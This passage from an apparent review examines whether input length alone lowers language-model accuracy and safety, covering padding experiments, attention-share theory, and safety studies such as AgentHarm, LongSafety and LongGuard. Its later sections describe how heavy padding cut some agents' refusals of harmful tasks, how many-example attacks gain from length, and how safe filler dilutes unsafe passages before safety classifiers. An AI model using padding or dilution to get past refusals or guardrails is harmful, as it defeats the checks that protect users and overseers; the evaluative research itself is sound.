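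With masked filler, accuracy on VarSum also changed unevenly with length. Llama scored 73% at 15,000 tokens, 27% at 26,250 and 47% at 30,000. With 100 problems, the 20-point rise is somewhat too large for sampling noise alone to explain, although it is the most striking of many changes between lengths. A simple length effect wouldn't produce an improvement.

The text and tables don't always agree. The text gives Llama's loss on HumanEval under whitespace as 19.4 points, but the table gives 31.7. Even by the table's figure, Llama lost more under masking (50 points), a difference of 30 problems out of 164.

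### Milder losses in closed models

Three closed models took the same tests with whitespace in the middle. Most of them lost far less than Llama and Mistral.

| Task | GPT-4o, without filler and change at 30,000 | Claude | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 100%, 0 | unreliable | 100%, 0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8%, −7.0 | 95.3%, −6.0 | 83.2%, +6.2 |
| MMLU | 82.4%, −1.0 | 82.2%, −67.6 | 81.9%, −3.9 |
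| HumanEval | 68.3%, −3.1 | 90.2%, −4.8 | 86.0%, −1.8 |

The VarSum and HumanEval rows in the Claude column are identical at every length, which is almost certainly a copying error. The figures fit HumanEval, which has 164 problems, rather than VarSum, which has 100 sums, because a score of 90.2% is 148 out of 164. The model is also labelled Claude 3.5 in the table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text.

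Claude's MMLU score fell to 14.6%, but probably not because it lost knowledge or reasoning ability. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so many of Claude's responses must have been confidently wrong or have named no valid option, and the second is more likely. Du and colleagues mention that closed models sometimes refused to copy out the evidence from long inputs. If Claude similarly refused to answer some questions here, part of the drop comes from refusals that were scored as errors.

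GPT-4o's 3.1-point loss on HumanEval amounts to only five problems. Gemini lost 11 points on HumanEval at 7,500 tokens, but 2.5 at 15,000 and 1.8 at 30,000, so the 11-point loss doesn't look like an effect of length. On GSM8K, Gemini improved with every amount of whitespace.

The abstract of Du and colleagues' published version reports accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85%. The 85% drop is Llama's on VarSum with essays as filler, which changed the input's content as well as its length. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini lost no accuracy on the same task.

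### Copying out the evidence before solving

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies the relevant parts of the long input, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only those parts and the question.

This raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7% with 26,250 tokens of essay filler. It also raised accuracy without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the benefit may come from seeing a cleaned-up problem. GPT-4o gained less on two RULER question-answering tasks. Its largest improvement was 4 points, at 32,000 tokens, on a task where it had scored 68.4%.

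A gain from this method doesn't show that length caused the original loss. The new prompt is shorter, but it also omits the essays or irrelevant documents that could have misled the model, so we would expect the same improvement if content did all the harm. The method is useful either way, provided the model finds every fact it needs in the first step, because the second step can't recover a missing one.

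### Attention as a competition for a fixed total

Liu's alternative starts from how a transformer shares out attention. In each attention head (one of many units that decide which earlier tokens to draw on), every token gets a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the evidence is

a\* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s\* is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of all other tokens.

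Attention depends exponentially on score, so a token with a low score gets very little of it. If the evidence scores 12 points higher than each filler token, it gets 99% of the attention with 1,000 filler tokens and 84% with 30,000. If two statements that score as high as the evidence replace the filler, the evidence gets only a third of the attention, even though the statements add little text to the prompt.

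Under the formula, filler can still reduce the attention on the evidence. If the evidence's attention score is only 8 points higher than each filler token's, 30,000 filler tokens reduce its share of attention to 9%. To keep at least half of the attention among N equally irrelevant tokens, the evidence needs a lead of at least ln N, which is 6.9 points for 1,000 tokens and 10.3 for 30,000. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models give the evidence a large enough lead.

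Similar text causes a further problem when its scores vary, because the more such tokens there are, the higher the best of them is likely to score by chance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this, in which the lead must grow with the square root of log N. A longer input then increases competition because it has more chances to include a near match.

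### The same length with different surroundings

Liu tested the idea on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, SmolLM2, OLMo and Llama families. Each prompt contained one piece of evidence at a random depth, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended with a question about the river's code. Liu measured the probability each model assigned to the right number and compared it with the probability it assigned when the prompt contained only the evidence and question.

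Liu kept the evidence in the same place and the total length fixed while changing the surrounding text. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was more statements about secret codes, each with a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. The masked version used neutral filler but hid all of it except the first few tokens, where models tend to put spare attention.

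The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 were as follows. The last column is for random numbers as neutral filler, at 32,000 tokens.

| Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Typical probability of the right code, relative to the short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral and visible, 32,000 tokens | 0.96 to 0.99 | 99.6% |
| The same filler, masked | 0.48 to 0.54 | 30% |
| Competing statements, 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.9% |

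The smaller Qwen, SmolLM2 and Llama also kept nearly all their accuracy with neutral filler, but only in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo's accuracy, however, fell to 0.91 with about 2,000 tokens of neutral filler.

The result with competing text is less surprising than it looks, because some of the added statements gave the river a different code and nothing in the prompt indicated which code was correct. Even a perfect reader couldn't have answered reliably. The prompts contained an average of 3.2 such contradictions at about 2,000 tokens and 50.5 at 32,000.

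Liu measured loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability fell. A model that splits its probability evenly between the evidence and k contradictions would lose ln(k + 1), which gives an estimate of the unavoidable loss. With one contradiction, this is 0.69, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen lost 1.37 in prompts of about 2,000 tokens. With 50, it is about 3.9, and Qwen's median loss at 32,000 tokens was 4.76. Qwen did worse than an even split in both cases, but at the longest length an even split would account for most of the loss.

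Statements that shared the format but named a different noun lowered accuracy much less than contradictory ones did. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy across the five models stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 when there was no contradiction, and fell to between 0.25 and 0.52 when there was at least one. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of similar but compatible statements at those lengths.

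Liu advises removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before worrying about the number of tokens. That is sensible for retrieved documents or an agent's notes, where an outdated value may sit next to the current one, but it doesn't follow that everything else in a long input is harmless.

### Predicting the loss from attention

Liu also identified the eight attention heads that gave the most attention to the evidence in the short prompt, then measured what share of their attention still went to it in the longer prompts. With competing filler, that share fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31, depending on the model.

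Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a\* explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss within each model, while the logarithm of context length explained 2% to 8%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, loss stayed almost at zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

The comparison favours attention over length as an explanation because length varied little. Most of the comparison used prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, a fourfold range, while the content ranged from harmless to contradictory. A second comparison used prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, also a fourfold range. It gave similar results for two models, with attention explaining about a third of the variance and length explaining 2% to 3%.

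Attention was also a weak predictor in trials without contradictions, where losses were small. It explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu didn't change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed, so the results show that attention predicts the loss but don't show that it causes the loss.

If there is a threshold near 0.35, neutral filler could still do harm eventually. A model's attention might decline gradually up to 30,000 tokens without causing failure, and the model might then fail quite suddenly at some greater length. It might reach that point much earlier in a task where the evidence stands out less than a sentence about a secret code.

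### Why hidden text is not neutral text

Masked filler halved Qwen's accuracy at 32,000 tokens, but the same filler hardly affected it when visible. This difference is hard to explain if masking only isolates the effect of length.

The likely reason is a gap in the position numbers. If the evidence occupies positions 1 to 40 and 30,000 masked tokens follow, the next token the model can attend to has position 30,041. In training, a token at that position normally came after 30,040 others, most of which the model could attend to. Its training included almost no examples of two short pieces of text separated by such a large gap.

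In the MMLU experiments, Liu removed the filler and raised the later position numbers by the filler's length, after checking on Llama that this gave the same result as masking. The model therefore processes a "30,000-token" masked prompt as a short prompt with a gap in its position numbers.

Visible filler may also help to carry information across the distance, as the rows of dots did in Brauer and colleagues' tests, and masking would prevent this. Liu didn't test this explanation. Masking lowered accuracy much less in the smallest Qwen model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

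These findings don't show that Du and colleagues' result was a fluke. Liu repeated the masked MMLU test with 1,000 questions on two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At 30,000 masked tokens the models lost 11 to 18 points, and every comparison with the unpadded baseline was statistically significant. The loss shows that these models perform badly with large jumps in position. The dispute is over whether this contributes to their difficulties with ordinary long texts.

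### Where the reply falls short

In Liu's main experiment, a model has to find one sentence and repeat a number. Du and colleagues also found that their models could usually find and copy the evidence in a long prompt, but they claimed that the problem arises afterwards, when the model has to use it. Near-perfect lookup scores therefore don't contradict their claim. Liu's results do weaken the evidence for it from tests with masked text, because masking damaged even the lookup.

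Liu's closest test of Du and colleagues' claim is small. In this test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers.

| Filler, 4,096 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Neutral text lowered this model's accuracy by 1.6 points, a drop that chance could explain even on 1,000 questions. Whitespace lowered it by 23 points, although Du and colleagues chose whitespace because it seemed the least distracting filler possible. It had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. A page of several thousand spaces is rare in training data, and the model may have reacted to that.

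This casts doubt on the best evidence for a pure length effect, Llama's 19-point loss on MMLU with whitespace in front. The loss might come from the length or from how unusual 30,000 blanks are as input. Neither study tested visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so their results don't directly show which.

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Du's Llama, lost only 2 points on GSM8K with 64,000 tokens of neutral prose in front. With 50 problems, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with a loss of 7 or 8 points, like those for Llama and Mistral with whitespace in front, but not with a loss of 20 points.

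A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of the disagreement. It would run VarSum and MMLU on the two open models that Du and colleagues tested, with 30,000 tokens of ordinary, irrelevant prose before the whole problem, and repeat this with several different texts. If accuracy held up, whitespace and masking would explain most of the losses. If accuracy fell as much as it did with whitespace, length would be the better explanation, since prose, whitespace and masked tokens have little else in common.

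### Most of the harm in the first 50 tokens

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that the harm from filler levelled off very early as the filler got longer. If the harm came from the amount of filler, it should have kept growing. They studied five open base models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured the logit of the correct answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities.

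In their running example, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. A sentence that stated the right answer raised the logit by 4.8. The irrelevant text didn't name another capital, so it wasn't competing with the evidence in Liu's sense.

They tried irrelevant prefixes of 1, 12, 50, 100 and 300 tokens. The damage had levelled off by about 50 tokens. With longer prefixes, the models carried over more of the irrelevant words, but the right answer's score didn't fall any further. The damage was similar when the irrelevant text came after the question or in the middle of it.

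A few attention heads account for part of the effect. These heads shift some attention from the question to the irrelevant text, and then contribute less to the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of them, roughly 1% of all heads, from attending to the added context. On four tasks that included mathematics and medical questions, this restored 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. The models still kept most of the benefit of helpful context.

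This suggests that the effect comes more from the presence of other text than from its amount. However, the tests only go up to 300 tokens, so a second kind of harm could begin at 10,000 tokens without showing up in them. A lower logit also doesn't necessarily change the answer.

Du and colleagues' length curves suggest that filler can do harm that barely depends on its length as well as harm that grows with it. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K with 7,500 tokens of whitespace, 8.5 with 15,000 and 7.0 with 30,000, as one would expect if any large block of filler did the same harm. Llama had already lost 11.5 points on MMLU with 3,750 tokens of whitespace in the middle, and lost only 8.7 more by 30,000. On VarSum, however, Llama's loss grew from 5 points at 3,750 tokens to 12 at 15,000 and 48 at 30,000.

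A short prompt with no filler is a poor baseline for measuring how the amount of filler affects accuracy. Adding a condition with 50 or 100 tokens of the same filler would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from having any irrelevant text at all. The gibberish study of July 2026 also supports this precaution, since ten tokens flipped some answers while average accuracy stayed stable.

### Placeholders that distract more than dots

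The type of token can matter even when the number is the same. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models. These models start with a row of placeholders called mask tokens and replace them with words over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Unlike masked filler, mask tokens are visible to the model.

A user often doesn't know how long the answer will be, so the software supplies more placeholders than necessary. Piskorz and colleagues tested whether the extra ones did harm. They gave models 10 useful examples of a rule, such as picking the adjective out of three words, mixed with 40 examples of a different rule. The answer was always one token, and only the first placeholder counted towards the score.

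Extra placeholders lowered the accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, by up to 23 points in its base version and 27 in its chat version. Replacing them with repeated dots reduced the losses to 3 and 10 points. Placeholders also tended to do more harm as the prompt included more irrelevant examples.

Dream, another diffusion model, was affected about equally by placeholders and dots, and lost only 6 to 8 points with about 20 placeholders. It began as an ordinary left-to-right model, so placeholders played a smaller part in its training, which may explain the difference. Piskorz and colleagues largely removed LLaDA's problem by training it to give the same answer however many placeholders followed, so the problem is more likely learned than a fixed limit of the design.

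These models work differently from ordinary chatbots, and the prompts were short, so the numbers don't apply to chatbots with long contexts. But other models may have learned to treat long runs of spaces as a sign of something unusual, just as LLaDA had learned that placeholders matter.

### Padding tests on recent models

Most of the models in this dispute are small or old. The few padding results for newer models suggest that moderate amounts of ordinary text do little harm to average accuracy, but these results come from short prompts or small tests.

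*VeriWorld* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning in 3D scenes, includes a check with 750 words (about 1,000 tokens) of padding. Each model attempted the same 20 versions of an object-placement task without padding, with repeated filler, and with coherent but irrelevant prose.

| Model | No padding | Repeated filler | Natural prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
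| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

All 13 changes in Claude's results went from success to failure (McNemar's test, p = 0.0002), so small-sample noise does not explain the drop. Natural prose of the same length changed nothing, so the repetition must have been responsible. An experimenter who used only repeated filler would have wrongly reported a severe length effect in Claude at 1,000 tokens.

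The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and a task that a model always solves can't reveal a small loss of ability.

The language of the filler can matter too. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested models on Korean spelling with up to 100 answer options. To separate the effect of the options from that of the longer prompt, it padded prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or numbered lists. The Gemini models were fairly stable across the paddings, but some other models did much worse, particularly with English text and 100 options.

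The gibberish study is larger and includes a more recent model, GPT-5.5, whose average accuracy changed little. But the study used only 10,000 tokens of filler, about 1% of the million-token windows that some flagship models now offer.

Recent models lose accuracy on much longer inputs when the task material grows too. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96% of tasks at 8,000 tokens, and accuracy fell quickly across models as the description of the environment grew. The longer descriptions also gave the agents more to search and keep track of, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

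No published study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on a fixed task padded with visible neutral text to 100,000 tokens or more, so it is unknown whether length alone lowers their accuracy at that scale.

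## Refusals and harmful tasks under padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests to agents and measured how often the agents refused. With 200,000 tokens of filler, one model's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while another's fell sharply from about 80%. Both shifts are too large to be due to chance. But the same two models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so the shifts may have little to do with safety.

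### How AgentHarm scores an agent

The tasks come from *AgentHarm*, a benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built at Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. Each task is an openly malicious request that takes two to eight simulated tools to carry out. In one, the agent has to order a fake passport using a search tool, a web page reader and an email tool.

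The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the task the agent completed. It comes from a checklist written for each task, with items such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and whether it emailed the right address. A separate language model, the refusal judge, reads the agent's messages and decides whether the agent refused.

Each harmful task also has a benign twin with the same structure. The twin of the passport task is to email a consulate about a lost passport. Comparing a model's results on the two versions helps distinguish unwillingness from inability. In the original tests, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, it scored 90.1%, almost the same as its 89.9% on the benign ones, so refusal accounted for nearly all of the gap between its overall harmful and benign scores.

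### Four paddings and two positions

Hadeliya and colleagues used four kinds of filler:

- random tokens;
- fiction unrelated to the task;
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages related to the task's harm category;
- other AgentHarm tasks, both harmful and benign, with an instruction to ignore them.

The filler went either between the system prompt and the task or directly after the task. Lengths ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, with an extra test at 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. The main results below are for random tokens placed after the task.

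| Model | Listed window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5% without filler, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | 80% without filler, 40% at 200,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% without filler, at most half that at 200,000 | Severe drop between 50,000 and 100,000, zero at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Slight fall up to 50,000, then a jump near the window's limit | Down 10 points at the longest setting |
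| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length, up to 150,000 | Stable up to 10,000, the longest tested |

Random tokens after the task are a harsh test, and both the type of filler and its position mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful tasks when the filler was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and other tasks. Placing random tokens before the task rather than after it slowed the decline in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, the only two models for which the study compares positions.

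The study compared different fillers only when they were placed after the task, and compared positions only with random tokens. It therefore has no results for ordinary prose placed before the task, which would come closest to testing length alone.

The filler made of other tasks has a further problem as a control for refusals, since some of those tasks are harmful and a model might refuse because of them.

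### Figures that disagree

According to the abstract, Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. In the results section, they halved from 80% to 40%. The abstract doesn't specify a filler or a position, and the text doesn't explain the difference. Both versions support the claim that refusals at least halved, and no one should quote a stronger claim until the logs are available. Hadeliya and colleagues said they would release them.

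The second puzzle is that the results section describes DeepSeek-V3.1 with 200,000 tokens of padding, although the study lists the model's context window as 128,000. According to an appendix, padding stopped at a model's maximum window if that was below 200,000 tokens, and the DeepSeek plots use token counts from the model's own tokeniser. The results section also mentions a jump in refusals as the padding approached the model's maximum. The longest DeepSeek prompts were therefore most likely just under 128,000 tokens, and "200K" was the label for the longest setting. If the team did send 200,000 tokens, the service must have rejected or shortened the prompts, and the scores would be for a different length.

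The abstract also claims that models with windows of one to two million tokens lost more than half of their performance by 100,000 tokens, on benign and harmful tasks alike. Only two of the models have windows that large. The claim fits Grok 4 Fast. But an appendix describes GPT-4.1-nano's benign scores as relatively stable up to 100,000 tokens, and they halved only at 200,000.

### Forty-four tasks per cell

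AgentHarm has 110 distinct tasks, each in four versions, with or without detailed instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to call first. Andriushchenko and colleagues list 264 public test items, which would be 66 tasks in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues report 176 items from 44 tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues used only the easiest version, with both the instructions and the hint, so that a lack of ability would not limit the scores. Each cell has 44 distinct tasks, so each task accounts for 2.3 percentage points.

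The team ran each cell at least three times, which gives 132 or more runs, but three attempts at the same task aren't three independent tasks. At a refusal rate of 40%, the standard error is somewhere between 4.3 points, if the 132 runs are fully independent, and 7.4 points, if a model always treats a given task the same way.

The next table converts the approximate percentages into tasks out of 44 and gives 95% Wilson intervals, treating each task as one result.

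| Reported or possible shift | Tasks out of 44 | Interval before | Interval after | Larger than noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano refusals, 5% to nearly 40% | 2 to 17 | 1% to 15% | 26% to 53% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast refusals, 80% to 40% | 35 to 18 | 66% to 89% | 28% to 56% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast refusals, 80% to 10% | 35 to 4 | 66% to 89% | 4% to 21% | Yes |
| A change in refusals from 10% to 20% | 4 to 9 | 4% to 21% | 11% to 35% | No |

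Fisher's exact test gives p-values below 0.001 for the first three shifts, even when the samples are treated as unpaired. The drop in benign scores for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast is also far too large to be noise.

With one run per task, a paired test needs at least six tasks to change outcome, all in the same direction, so no net change below about 14 points can be significant. Repeated runs make somewhat smaller changes detectable. DeepSeek's 10-point fall on benign tasks amounts to about four tasks, and its harm score rose between zero and 50,000 tokens while its refusals fell slightly. None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. Differences between fillers ranked next to each other may also be due to chance.

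The breakdown by type of harm is even weaker evidence, because each of the eight categories has only five or six of the 44 tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's safety training neglected disinformation and copyright, because the model refused none of those tasks. But if a model refuses none of the six tasks in a category, its true refusal rate there could be as high as 39%.

The error bars don't show how precise the refusal rates are. The plots label them "1σ", and an appendix describes them as the standard deviation over at least three runs and all samples. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time, the standard deviation over samples is 49 percentage points. The standard deviation of three run averages would mostly reflect how much the model varies on the same 44 tasks. Neither is the standard error of the refusal rate. Even a bar of one standard error on each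 side would contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time.

All four models also received the same random padding, generated from one fixed seed, so the results may partly reflect that particular text.

A paired test typically needs about 100 tasks to detect a 10-point change. AgentHarm has barely that many, and its creators keep 30% of them private.

### What a refusal means when the model is lost

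A refusal rate is supposed to measure how often a model recognises and declines harmful requests, but after 200,000 random tokens, the model may fail to identify the request.

For three of the four models, Hadeliya and colleagues took the refusal judge's instructions from AgentHarm. Under these instructions, a response counts as a refusal if it cites ethical or legal reasons, points to a legal alternative, or is very short and clearly declines. A response that cites missing information or a technical fault doesn't count. These rules can put quite different failures in the same category.

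| What the agent does | Likely verdict | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm and declines | Refusal | 0 |
| Has lost the task and replies only that it can't assist | Refusal | 0 |
| Replies that it can't find a task | Not a refusal, unless the judge misreads it | 0 |
| Writes about the filler, or produces gibberish | Not a refusal | 0 |
| Calls a tool or two, then declines | Refusal | Partial credit |
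| Carries out the task | Not a refusal | High |

Losing track of the task could raise one model's refusal rate and lower another's. GPT-4.1-nano may have fallen back on a stock apology, which would count as a refusal, while Grok 4 Fast may have produced irrelevant text, which would not. This possible explanation would account for both models' refusal rates changing at lengths where they also failed at benign tasks. The fall in Grok's refusals is less alarming because its harm score also fell sharply, which suggests that the agent was not doing the harmful tasks instead.

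Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that something other than safety training may have triggered some of the refusals. They also question whether refusal rate is a useful measure without a way to identify the trigger.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. To save money, the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge for three of the models, including GPT-4.1-nano itself, after the two judges gave nearly identical verdicts on a validation subset. The smaller judge missed many refusals by GPT-5, which tends to decline by offering a harmless alternative, so the team went back to GPT-4o for GPT-5 and tightened the instructions. The change was sensible, but it makes GPT-5's refusal rate hard to compare with the others.

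Grok 4 Fast presents a further complication because xAI's API puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy at the start of every prompt and filters some inputs (*Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025). With these safeguards, the model answered 8% to 10% of AgentHarm's harmful requests in xAI's own test. According to the card, the policy text greatly reduces harmful responses. If Grok's refusals depend largely on that text, padding could reduce them simply by making the model follow early instructions less closely. Hadeliya and colleagues reached Grok through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, and note that they can't separate provider filters from the model's own behaviour.

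### Telling refusal from confusion

Benign twins are the most useful check. Suppose GPT-4.1-nano refuses 17 of the 44 harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens. If it also refuses 15 of the benign twins, most of its refusals are unrelated to harm. If it refuses none of the twins, it is still distinguishing harmful tasks from benign ones. The difference between the two refusal rates is therefore the figure to plot against length. Hadeliya and colleagues plotted refusals on benign tasks, but they say little about them in the text beyond noting that Grok 4 Fast may refuse some.

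The reported scores for GPT-4.1-nano allow a rough version of this check. At 200,000 tokens, its benign score had halved and its harm score had fallen to a third. If the model had only lost track of the task, equally often in both sets, the two scores should have fallen by the same factor. The larger fall in the harm score fits a halving in both sets plus extra refusals on harmful tasks alone. The share of harmful tasks not refused fell from 95% to 60%, and half of 60/95 is 0.32, close to a third. This suggests that some of the new refusals were real responses to harm, but the evidence is weak because it is hard to tell a twofold fall from a threefold one with 44 tasks. At 800,000 tokens, the model's scores on harmful and benign tasks were similar and its refusal rate was lower, as expected if it mostly failed at both.

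Hadeliya and colleagues also measured delayed refusals, in which the agent called at least one tool before refusing. An agent that searches for the right thing and then declines has evidently found the task, so its refusal is less likely to be confusion, but its early steps may already have done harm. Only a small share of refusals were delayed. That share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast, and the team suggests that long contexts make models worse at recognising harm early. However, the raw counts matter more than the share, and they are tiny at this sample size. If 2 of 35 refusals are delayed on short prompts and 2 of 18 on long ones, the share nearly doubles although the number of delayed refusals stays the same.

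People should also read the transcripts. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked their refusal judge by hand on models and questions they hadn't used to develop it, but only without padding, when agents rarely produce gibberish. A length experiment needs such a check at every length. With 132 runs per cell, two people could read every transcript at the shortest and longest lengths and sort each into one of the table's six outcomes without knowing its length. The refusal rate would then exclude confused replies.

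Asking the agent to restate its task before acting would take less work. Du and colleagues used a similar test for accuracy, and the same limitation applies here. The question may also make the agent more likely to notice the harm, so it should be asked in separate runs.

### Safety with relevant documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, separates content from length more directly, though on much shorter inputs. It has 1,543 cases, each with web documents on a sensitive topic and an instruction that invites an unsafe response. The documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,000 tokens. Another language model judged whether each response was safe, not whether the model refused. A confused or irrelevant response would probably be judged safe, so a model losing track of the task can't easily explain a fall in safety here.

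All 16 models were less safe with the documents than with the instruction alone, but the long version is scored more strictly. It runs each case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and counts the case as safe only if both responses are safe. The short version needs one safe response. The last column below shows the effect the stricter rule alone would have if the two responses were independent and each as safe as the short one.

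| Model | Instruction alone | With documents | Effect of the scoring rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rule could explain about 9 of the 12 points lost. Two responses to the same instruction probably agree more often than independent ones would, so the rule's real effect is likely smaller. The rule can't explain most of Llama's fall. With 1,543 cases, sampling noise is only two or three points either way.

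Lu and colleagues then used 400 of the cases to test the effect of content. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) received the instruction alone, with random words, with irrelevant documents, or with the original relevant documents. For each instruction, the three kinds of added text were the same length, so the random words and the irrelevant documents each served as a context-fill control for the relevant documents. All four models were least safe with the relevant documents. Results with random words and irrelevant documents were similar.

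The difference between the three kinds of context was small for the Llama models and larger for the GPT-4o models. Since Llama became much less safe on the full benchmark, random words alone probably caused much of that drop. That would be an effect of length, or of having any other text in the prompt. The irrelevant documents weren't fully neutral, because they came from other LongSafety cases. For example, an instruction about privacy might have been paired with an article on drug trafficking.

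Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length on 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words. They split the documents into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini rate each one's relevance to the topic, and built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew from nothing to the full documents. The GPT-4o models became much less safe between zero and 500 words and then hardly changed.

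For GPT-4o, a few relevant paragraphs caused nearly all the harm, and thousands of further words added little. Kukreja and colleagues found a similar early levelling-off with irrelevant text. The Llama result is closer to a length effect, but the longer versions also contained more material on the harmful topic. Padding the best 500 words with neutral prose would separate the effect of length from that of content.

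With 200 cases, a safety rate near 40% has a margin of about 7 points either way, so sampling noise could explain the small changes between later lengths but not the large early drop. The judge agreed with human labels on 92% of 500 test samples. Lu and colleagues removed the judge's context-summary step for prompts that had no context, so prompts with and without context were judged slightly differently. The overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether errors were equally common at every length.

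Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length was the main factor in the success of many-example attacks, even when the text was meaningless.

### Tests by developers

The models in these studies are now old. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, a 2026 study, covered 15 frontier models with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, but on a harder task than refusing a padded request.

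Developers' tests tend to use realistic conversations or agent runs rather than filler. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes multi-turn safety evaluations in which the model performed about as well as Sonnet 4.6 overall and tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation. Tests like these don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

In a 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI argues that evaluations should match real runs in length as well as in the kinds of work they involve. For this reason, it turned failures it had observed during internal use into adversarial tests. Such tests are a better guide to an agent's behaviour in deployment than random tokens, but each would need a context-fill control to show whether length caused a failure.

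## Safety classifiers that read long inputs

A safety classifier, also known as a guardrail, is a separate model that reads a user's prompt or another model's response and labels it safe or unsafe. Developers use classifiers to catch what the main model fails to refuse. Long inputs pose a different problem for classifiers than for a model that answers a padded question, because one unsafe passage makes the whole text unsafe. A 100-word unsafe passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. Adding safe text therefore dilutes the unsafe passage as well as lengthening the input.

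In August 2026, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tried to separate the two. (This is Ziyang Chen, not the Chen who studied many short texts in one prompt.)

### How LongGuard builds its inputs

1. The team took about 15,200 passages from 17 existing test sets. Each was a prompt or a response with a label of safe or unsafe.
2. They cut text from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles into pieces of at most 2,048 characters. Several of the classifiers then scored every piece, both as a prompt and as a response, and the team discarded any piece that any of them flagged.
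3. They surrounded each passage with this filler to reach one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest inputs come to about 44,000 tokens. The passage stood at the start, at the end or at one of three points between.
4. They made two versions of each input, one with random filler and one with filler on a similar topic, for a total of 30,400.
5. For the control, they filled another 8,800 inputs with copies of a single unsafe passage, so that the unsafe share stayed at 100% at every length.

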